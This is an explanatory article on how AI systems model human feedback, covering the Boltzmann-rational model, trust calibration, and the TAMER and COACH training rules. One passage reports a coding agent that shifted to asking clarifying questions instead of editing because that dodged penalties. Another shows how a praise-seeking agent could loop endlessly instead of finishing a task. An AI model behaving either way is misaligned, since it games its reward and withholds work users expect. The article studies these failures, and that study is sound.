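# How an AI's model of human feedback affects joint performance and trust

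## What an AI assumes about its human partner

An AI system working with a person has to infer what the person wants from what they do, which requires some assumption about how people behave. Suppose someone asks a writing assistant for an email, reads the draft and deletes its second sentence. The log would look the same whether the sentence was wrong, was unsuitable for this recipient, or was something the person had asked for five minutes earlier and no longer wanted. If the sentence was wrong, the assistant should stop writing sentences like it. If it was only unsuitable for this recipient, the assistant should save such sentences for other emails. If the person changed their mind, the assistant should change nothing.

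The assistant's human model determines which interpretation of a person's feedback the assistant acts on. A human model is any rule, written by hand or learned from data, that an AI or its designers use to predict or interpret a person's behaviour. Feedback here means anything a person does that the AI treats as information about what they want, such as praise, a correction, a choice, a demonstration, a rating, or a deleted sentence.

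Existing systems interpret such edits differently. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, train language models on the changes that users make to drafts. They assume that people edit because the draft is deficient and that more editing means a worse draft, so a user's change of mind also counts against the draft. The system in *Promptile* (2026), which suggests reusable fragments of a user's earlier prompts, comes closer to the "wrong place" reading because it lowers a fragment's priority in situations similar to those where the user often removes it. The email assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) learns only from edits to format and style. It is instructed to skip edits to content, such as a date, and to note the stage of the work at which the user made the change. Skipping content edits seems sensible, since a new date more likely reflects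 scheduling than a preference about how emails are written.

Even if an AI assumes that the draft was deficient, its designer must still decide how it should learn from the user's edit. Misra and colleagues point out that a designer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the new version over the old, or to keep the amount of editing low. The choice matters when a hurried user fixes only the worst line. The edited text is still better than the original, so the preference holds, but the text is a poor example to imitate.

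Misspecification is a mismatch between an AI's model of people and how they really behave. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a wrong assumption about how the person chose harmed the AI's inferences far more than the person's irrationality did.

### Feedback, next actions and trust

An AI can use a model of its human partner to interpret feedback, predict what the person will do next, and track how their trust in the AI and their use of it change over time. Many systems explicitly model only one of these.

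Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, combines the first two. It predicts a programmer's next action and, if the prediction looks good enough, displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a post by Cursor employees, gives a simplified version of the scoring, in which an accepted suggestion scores +0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore beats showing nothing only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. (The real scoring also takes account of a suggestion's size, among other things.) In the simplified version, every rejection lowers the score by the same amount, whether the code was wrong or the programmer was thinking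 about something else.

Those three numbers are a small reward function, which scores how good each outcome or action is. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. For Cursor Tab, the situation is the state of the code, and the possible actions are making a particular suggestion or making none. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, observes the rewards, and adjusts the policy to choose high-reward actions more often.

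Behaviour cloning trains a predictor to output the action that people took in each recorded situation, without using a reward function. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), mentions a small drone that learned to fly along forest trails from a hiker's camera images, each labelled with the direction the hiker took. The same technique produces a human model when the aim is to predict the person instead of replacing them. Its known weakness is that a small mistake can lead the predictor into situations absent from the recordings, where its errors compound.

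A designer can also learn from live users instead of building a simulated one. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post about Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues remark that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. They therefore train the agent on real responses, such as whether its edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. This removes the error of simulating people, but someone still has to decide what the responses mean. At one point the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often welcome, but the reward function favored them without limit, and the company had to change it to keep the agent editing.

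Trust is the easiest of these to leave out. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses an AI that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The update may lead her into wrong decisions, because she learned when to trust the AI by using the old version. A developer who looks only at accuracy in effect assumes that the doctor's reliance will adjust by itself.

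### The Boltzmann-rational model

The most common formal human model treats whatever a person does as a choice among options, and assumes that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best one:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The probability that the person chooses an option is exp(β × value) for that option divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The value of an option depends on the person's goal, which the AI does not know. When the parameter β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, their chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

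Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of human behaviour can be treated as choices among alternatives. The designer has to specify what the person could have done instead, and what each of those options would mean for the AI's own behaviour. If someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Praise is also treated as a choice, in which the person prefers what the robot did to what they had expected of it. But nobody observes the list of alternatives, and a wrong list can lead to wrong conclusions, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If the list for the deleted sentence contains only "keep" and "delete", the AI can infer that this email is better without the sentence, but not whether the sentence would work well somewhere else.

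The formula is still widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model for training language models on human preferences, with β usually fixed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to switch a robot off.

An example shows what β does. An assistant offers a person two drafts, one short and one thorough. The person wants either brevity (goal A) or detail (goal B), and the two goals are equally likely before the person chooses. A draft is worth 1 if it matches the person's goal and 0 if it doesn't. The person picks the short one.

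If the goal is A, the chance of that pick is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. If the goal is B, the same pick is a slip, with a chance of 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. The two goals started out equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives goal A a probability of 0.73 after the pick if the AI assumes β = 1, and 0.993 if it assumes β = 5.

If the person's real β is 1 but the AI assumes 5, the AI is almost certain of the goal after a single choice, even though such a person picks the draft that suits them less 27% of the time. Each pick multiplies the odds of the goal it fits by exp(β), about 2.7 under the correct model and about 148 under the wrong one. An AI with the correct model would need to see the person pick the short draft five more times than the thorough one to be that confident.

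In this symmetrical case, the wrong β distorts the AI's confidence but doesn't change its best guess, and with enough choices the AI would identify the true goal under either value. The wrong β does harm when the AI acts early. An assistant that keeps asking questions until it is 95% sure would stop after one pick if it assumed β = 5, but with β = 1 it would continue until one draft led by three picks.

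With more goals and options, the best guess can also become less accurate. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under their true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. One slip can then lead the AI to nearly rule out what the person wants. They note that earlier work often set β to 1 by default or to some other constant, and they advise designers who cannot estimate it to err on the low side. A low value mostly makes the AI slower, since it needs more feedback before it commits to a goal. Experiments with real people are needed to determine whether their departures from the best choice resemble the formula's random slips.

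### Joint performance and its two baselines

Whether an AI's model of a person is good enough depends partly on the results it leads to. Joint performance is what the human and the AI achieve together, compared with what each achieves alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measures the performance of teams in which the AI recommends and the person decides. Each decision earns a reward based on its quality and cost, and the team's score is the sum of these rewards.

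A human-AI team can be compared with the human alone or the AI alone, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the team looks successful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the result augmentation when the team beats the human alone and synergy when it beats both. They cite an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so the team did better than the people but worse than the AI. In the same experiment's bird-classification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. The hotel reviews look like the more typical case, since *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports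 that teams on average beat the human alone but fall short of the better of the two. Still, the human baseline is the relevant one wherever law or safety rules out full automation.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a person overrules an AI is a matter of reliance, which is easily confused with trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output, whether they accept, override or ignore it. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on the operator's confidence in their own skill.

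Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the AI can do. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust that is well calibrated overall can still be too high or too low in particular cases. The doctor with the new 98% accurate system might trust it about the right amount on the whole but too much for elderly patients.

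Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. They measure reliance by counting how often people accept or override the AI's advice. The two can diverge. Lee and See report an experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. This suggests that people who say they are ready to trust a machine can still pay attention to its errors.

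Acceptance rates have a different shortcoming, which is that they count good and bad decisions together. Jain reports that Cursor's retrained model had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This suggests that it distracted programmers less, but doesn't show how much of the accepted code was correct. Judging reliance requires knowing when the AI was correct, then counting false accepts (taking wrong advice) separately from false overrides (rejecting right advice).

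In a game that Bansal and colleagues devised, two players can accept an AI's advice equally often and earn different amounts. The AI, called Marvin, labels objects as defective or not, and at first it is right 80% of the time. A player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct label and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. The player can also decline the advice and have the object labelled correctly for no gain or loss. Someone who always accepts breaks even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and so does someone who accepts 80% of the labels at random. A player who accepts exactly when Marvin is right also accepts 80% of the time, but earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

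More trust would not help the player who already accepts everything, and it would cost the last player money if it led to even a few wrong acceptances. When the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% halfway through the game but moved its errors to new kinds of object, teams scored lower than those that kept the old version, because players had to relearn when to accept. Telling players, truthfully, that Marvin had become more accurate might well have lowered their scores further.

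## Training an agent with praise and punishment

People who can't program a robot or demonstrate a task to it can often still tell whether it is doing well. Researchers have therefore built agents that learn from a trainer who watches them and presses one button for "good" and another for "bad". These researchers had to ask what a button press means years before companies used ratings of chat replies as a training reward.

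An agent can treat each press as reward and try to collect as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues describe a system like this, in which each press counted as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counted as 0. It learned useful behaviour when trainers were consistent, but did worse as their feedback became less consistent. TAMER and COACH, the two methods compared here, instead treat a press as a comment on what the agent has just done. They differ in whether that comment depends on how well the agent was already behaving.

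### Two models of the trainer

TAMER is short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". As Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe it, the agent learns to predict how the trainer will score each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. In its simplest form, the update after a press is:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

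Here s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, and h is the value of the press, such as +1 or −1. Ĥ(s, a) is the score the agent currently predicts for that action in that situation. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves towards h. If η is 1 for the first press, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the prediction is the average of all the press values so far.

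A TAMER agent doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has considered an action's consequences before judging it. It also doesn't update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In their human model, a press tells the agent whether the action was better or worse than its current behaviour. The formal name for this difference is the advantage:

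A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

π is the agent's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, while V^π(s) is the expected total if it follows π from state s onwards. Both totals usually give less weight to later rewards.

Suppose actions a, b and c lead to totals of 0, 6 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes a, V is close to 0, so b has an advantage of about +6 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes c, V is close to 10, so b has an advantage of about −4 and c has an advantage of about 0. A trainer who follows this model will punish an action they used to praise, and will stop praising the best action once the agent takes it consistently.

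The COACH update, in the notation of Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, is:

θ ← θ + α f ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, and f is the value of the press. πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The last term, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The agent doesn't store a score for each action.

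### Fading praise under each rule

An invented example shows how the two rules can give different results. An agent habitually takes action a, which is a bad choice. The trainer gives +1 the first four times the agent tries b, which is better. The agent then discovers c, which is better still, and gets +1 the first two times it takes c. When the agent next tries b, the trainer gives −1. The agent then takes c six more times, and the trainer gives 0 each time, thinking the lesson is over.

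Action b has an average score of (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, and c has an average of 2 / 8 = 0.25. An agent that chooses by these averages would go back to b.

This result depends on recording silence as a score of 0. Knox and Stone's published version of TAMER ignores silence, so c would average 1.0 and come first. But the problem returns if the praise weakens instead of stopping. If each of the last six presses is worth 0.25, c averages 3.5 / 8, or about 0.44, which is still below 0.6.

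MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid reward presses that added up to a large score. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward. Because that press was much weaker than the earlier bursts, it lowered the score for staying still below the score for driving forward.

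To trace COACH through the first set of presses, suppose the agent starts with an 80% chance of taking a and a 10% chance each of taking b and c. It holds a preference for each action, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its preference. For such a policy, the update adds αf(1 − p) to the preference for the action taken, where p is that action's current probability, and subtracts αf times its own probability from the preference for each other action. With α = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

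| After these presses | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| +1 for b, four times | 12% | 81% | 6% |
| +1 for c, twice | 15% | 32% | 53% |
| −1 for b, once | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| 0 for c, six times | 14% | 13% | 73% |

COACH ends up favouring the right action. Praise has a large effect when the action is unusual. The agent had only a 6% chance of taking c, so the first +1 raises its preference for c by 0.94. The six silences don't weaken c, and six weak presses would have strengthened it further.

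COACH doesn't guarantee this result for every step size. With α = 0.1, the same presses leave the agent taking action a 69% of the time, b 16% and c 15%. But a trainer who behaved as COACH assumes would not have given this agent those presses. They would have kept praising b, because b would still have been an improvement.

### Whether people judge actions by the agent's past behaviour

Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested it. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback over time, but the trainers might have been getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues made tiredness an unlikely explanation for their experiment's result by looking at whether people's feedback on the same action was positive or negative.

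The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

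The dog followed a script. It made two trips in the style the participant had been told to expect, but on the third trip every dog behaved like an alright dog. Feedback on the first step of that trip averaged +9.8 when the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright, and −10.8 when it had been good. People who had seen a bad dog therefore tended to praise the same step that the others tended to punish.

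This is good evidence against the assumption that an action has a fixed score, but weaker evidence that people report the advantage. An alright dog that behaves as usual has an advantage of about zero, but participants punished it. If they were reporting the advantage, they would also have punished the formerly good dog most. Its average was instead closer to zero than the alright dog's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps many participants gave credit for an improvement but otherwise judged the dog against the shortest route, as their instructions encouraged.

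COACH also requires trainers to have a reasonable idea of the agent's current policy, which they can only infer from its actions. People seem fairly good at this. In a separate experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 37 people trained a dog that improved over several days. Their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, but the correlation was only 0.44 for its day-to-day improvement.

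The dog in that experiment was also following a script, so the participants' feedback had no effect on it. They still rated it as moderately responsive (3.45 out of 5 on average) and thought they had trained it well. A trainer's belief that an agent is learning from them is therefore poor evidence that it is.

### Training the TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on the TurtleBot with five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so the program applied each button press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so one press could affect a whole sequence.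 The +4 button affected much earlier actions than the other buttons did.

The robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

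With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts. It tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the earlier ones. When it was supposed to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, training on the cylinder damaged what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course.

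The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, such as gradually giving less praise. The test shows that an informed trainer can use these strategies to teach a real robot quickly, but it does not show that an ordinary user would do as well.

Arumugam and colleagues later combined COACH with a neural network and trained agents in the video game Minecraft from raw images, in 10 to 15 minutes of interaction. Their program stores past presses and reuses them to get more from each one. However, COACH assumes that a press judges the policy the agent had at the time, so an old press may not apply to the current policy. The program adjusts for how likely the agent now is to take the old action, but it cannot account for whether the trainer would still praise it.

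### Praise that an agent can collect

Ho and colleagues asked whether people use rewards and punishments as incentives or as messages about which actions are correct. The two uses call for different patterns of feedback. Someone who wants a dog to walk along a path into a house might give it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog will learn the route if it takes each biscuit to mean "that was correct", but if it simply wants biscuits, it can get more by stepping back and walking the same stretch again.

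Suppose the route has four steps, each correct step earns 1, stepping back earns 0, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the dog by 10%. Walking straight into the house, where the rewards end, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. Stepping forward and back forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + ..., which approaches 5.26. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. A trainer can remove it by withholding the rewards along the way or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel those rewards.

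In the first experiment, participants judged single steps by 24 dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs were supposed to go up a path and across to a house while avoiding a garden. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the participant had separately said that a dog would find the mix of rewards and punishments worth having. Most participants therefore created incentives that, by their own account of what dogs like, would have kept a reward-seeking dog out of the house.

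People may praise generously at first and remove the rewarding loops as the dog improves, so the second set of experiments followed a single dog over time. In the longer version, with 41 participants, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days. Praise for correct steps along the way fell steadily but was still clearly positive on day 12. That day, the dog walked a six-step loop through the garden and back to its starting point, and the total feedback for the loop was slightly positive on average but not distinguishable from zero. Participants had thus reduced the total feedback for this loop, though other loops may still have earned net positive feedback.

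These results fit neither TAMER's human model nor COACH's exactly. TAMER's fixed scores don't explain why praise fades. If people reported only the advantage, as COACH assumes, praise for a dog that had been perfect for a week should have been close to zero, but it wasn't. People seem to adjust their praise to the learner while still using some of it to confirm that an action is correct.

Trainers also differ from one another. The first experiment had two large groups. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, so they rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. An agent using either TAMER or COACH could learn from the second group that walking away from the house is fine.

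### Where COACH can fail

The kind of feedback a trainer will give is not known in advance. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore analyses COACH under three kinds. With reward feedback, the trainer scores only the immediate result of an action. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches the behaviour they want and 0 if it doesn't. The third kind, advantage feedback, is the one COACH assumes.

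They found that COACH can settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback because it ignores the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 now and 10 on the next step, or go right for 10 now. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH acts as if γ were 1 and goes left regardless.

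Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, uses this update:

θ ← θ + α γᵗ e f

The exponent t is the number of steps since the current attempt began, and e is the sum of ∇θ log πθ(a | s) over every action in the attempt so far. The other symbols are as before. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. For reward and advantage feedback, this means learning settles at a policy that no small change would improve, or occasionally at a point that only looks like one.

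Shah and colleagues' objection to the original COACH is narrower than their abstract implies. According to the abstract, COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but in their analysis they accept that it should converge under advantage feedback. They also note, citing Ho and colleagues, that people don't typically give reward feedback. The objection therefore matters most for trainers who keep marking actions as right or wrong, as many of Ho's participants did.

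E-COACH has its own problem with those trainers because its update adds up feedback over an attempt, as a reward-seeking agent would. The proof for policy feedback assumes that an agent that always acts correctly earns 1 at every step forever. If the feedback stops when the agent reaches its goal, as it did when the dog entered the house, the earlier arithmetic applies and walking back and forth can earn more total feedback than finishing. The factor γᵗ also gives late feedback almost no weight in a long attempt. With γ = 0.9, a press at step 50 has about 0.5% of the weight of a press at the start.

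The paper's experiments ran in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with feedback computed by a program, so they don't show how E-COACH would perform with human trainers.

### Learning how a particular trainer gives feedback

An agent could instead try to work out what kind of trainer it has. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed two early algorithms that interpret feedback according to the trainer's teaching strategy, including what the trainer means by silence. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, later work by Loftin's group found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish. Which strategy trainers used depended partly on their experience of training pets.

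Suppose an agent's estimate of the chance that its last action was right is 50%, and the trainer says nothing. A trainer who mainly rewards might stay silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, so silence lowers the estimate to 20%. A trainer who mainly punishes might stay silent after 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, so silence raises the estimate to 80%.

Instructions can also change what a trainer's silence means. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as disapproval. To perform well, the agent had to interpret each trainer's silence the way that trainer had been told it would.

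SABL, an algorithm from Loftin's group, can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it still assumes feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. So it can learn that a trainer is often silent after correct actions, but not that the trainer praised those actions at first and stopped once the agent had learned them.

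## Inferring a goal from someone who may or may not be teaching

A person can also show a robot what they want by doing the task. The robot then has to infer the goal from the person's actions, which mean different things depending on whether the person is just doing the task or trying to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which a robot should assume when it can't tell.

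In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a destination. If the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed and the person only wants to get there, they are equally likely to take either route. If the grass is allowed and the person wants the robot to know this, they always take the grass.

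Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is allowed, and then the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is just walking, the chance falls to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

### Two models of the person

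Milli and Dragan call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they choose actions that inform the robot. Their literal person is Boltzmann-rational:

P_lit(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

Here d is a demonstration, such as a walk along the pavement, r is the reward function the person has in mind, and r(d) is the reward it gives that demonstration. A literal robot assumes that it is watching a literal person and applies Bayes' rule. If every reward function is equally likely beforehand, the robot's belief B afterwards is:

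B_lit(r | d) ∝ P_lit(d | r)

The pedagogic person favours demonstrations that would lead this literal robot to the truth:

P_ped(d | r) ∝ B_lit(r | d)

A pedagogic robot assumes it is watching such a person, so its belief B_ped(r | d) is proportional to P_ped(d | r). The grass example is slightly simplified, because a person who followed the pedagogic formula exactly would take the allowed grass 75% of the time, not always.

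### Why the literal assumption is safer

An invented task shows how the four pairings of person and robot compare. After watching the person, the robot has to make a delivery. Crossing the grass is worth 4 if it is allowed and −4 if it isn't, while the pavement is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, which subtracts 1 from the total.

Both robots cross the grass after seeing the person do so. If the person took the pavement, the pedagogic robot takes it too. The literal robot still sees a one-third chance that the grass is allowed, so asking is worth 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 on average, and it asks. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

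| Real person | Robot's assumption | Average payoff | Where the team loses out |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2 | Nowhere |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.5 | The robot asks when the grass is forbidden |
| Literal | Literal | 1.25 | The robot asks whenever the person took the pavement |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1 | The robot avoids allowed grass half the time |

Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof compares each row with the next:

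1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot raise the payoff.
2. The pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, so replacing them with a literal person cannot raise it either.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so bringing back the pedagogic robot cannot help.

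This works even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as they do no worse than someone who isn't teaching.

Mistaking a teacher for a literal person therefore never leaves the team worse off than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. But this comparison changes the person as well as the robot, and a designer can choose only the robot. In the delivery task, wrongly assuming the person is literal lowers the payoff by 0.5, while wrongly assuming the person is teaching lowers it by only 0.25. If more than a third of people are teaching, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff. The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worst-case payoff (1.25 here) is at least as high as the pedagogic robot's (1 here).

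### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations from an experiment in *Showing versus doing*, a 2016 paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. The robot had to work out from a person's path which one was true.

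One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The pedagogic model allows for such detours by giving the simulated person a bonus at each step for raising a literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

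As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant. The theorem ranks the pedagogic robot first with people who are teaching because it assumes that the robot's model of a teacher is correct. The pedagogic robot did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model, so real teachers evidently behaved differently from the model.

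Part of the explanation is that some people in the second group weren't teaching much. The literal model fit 89.7% of the first group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the second group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a second group in which only 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic behavior. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate when everyone had an even mix, but 90% accurate when the mix was estimated for each person. At 90% it would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

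Giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not make its inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how prediction and inference can come apart. Suppose nine recorded actions come from people with one of two goals. Six of the actions are ones that only people with a particular goal ever take, so they reveal the goal whatever their exact frequency. The other three are an ambiguous action, taken once by someone with the first goal and twice by people with the second. One model gets the frequencies of the revealing actions right but treats the ambiguous action as equally likely under both goals. Another misjudges one of those frequencies but correctly makes the ambiguous action twice as likely under the second goal. The first model gives the recorded actions four times the probability that the second does, yet the second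 is better at inferring the goals. (It gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for the first. The paper's printed figure for the second model has an exponent wrong, but the conclusion holds.)

Deliberate teaching can still help a robot learn. The experiment's best result came from people who were teaching a literal robot, and *Showing versus doing* likewise found that standard inference algorithms benefit from deliberate teaching. The experiment leaves open how people would teach a robot they had got to know, because the participants thought another person would watch them and never saw what the learner inferred from their demonstration. In a later article on communicative demonstrations, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetition and exaggeration carry special meaning because the actor and the observer both understand that the actor is trying to convey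 something. A person may not expect a robot to understand this.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model can do

The pedagogic robot did worse than one with a cruder human model, even though its own model was a respectable one from cognitive science, fitted to this kind of data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small errors in a human model can lead to large errors in the inferred goal, and gives conditions under which the errors in the inferred goal stay small.

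They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as the two differ more. Their negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a dial. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as they like, but for whom the squared error in the robot's inferred goal exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two possible goals.

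Suppose a person wants a dial that runs from 0 to 1 set low. This person almost always behaves as the robot expects, but has a huge and irrational preference for a tiny range of settings right next to 1. The range is so narrow that the person still rarely chooses a setting in it, which keeps the error in the robot's model of the person small. But the only action the robot has recorded happens to fall in that range, so the robot concludes that the person wants the dial high.

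The construction puts the person's quirk exactly where the recorded data lie, and those data don't represent how the person usually acts. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Under two conditions, they prove a more hopeful result:

average of (inferred goal − true goal)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

Each goal here is a number, or a list of numbers, that sets the reward function. D is the divergence between the model and the person, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c is a positive constant that comes from the second condition.

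The first condition is that a single goal fits the data best. The second, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the goal, bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. The curve can then have only one peak, so an action that becomes less likely as the goal moves in one direction cannot become more likely again further on.

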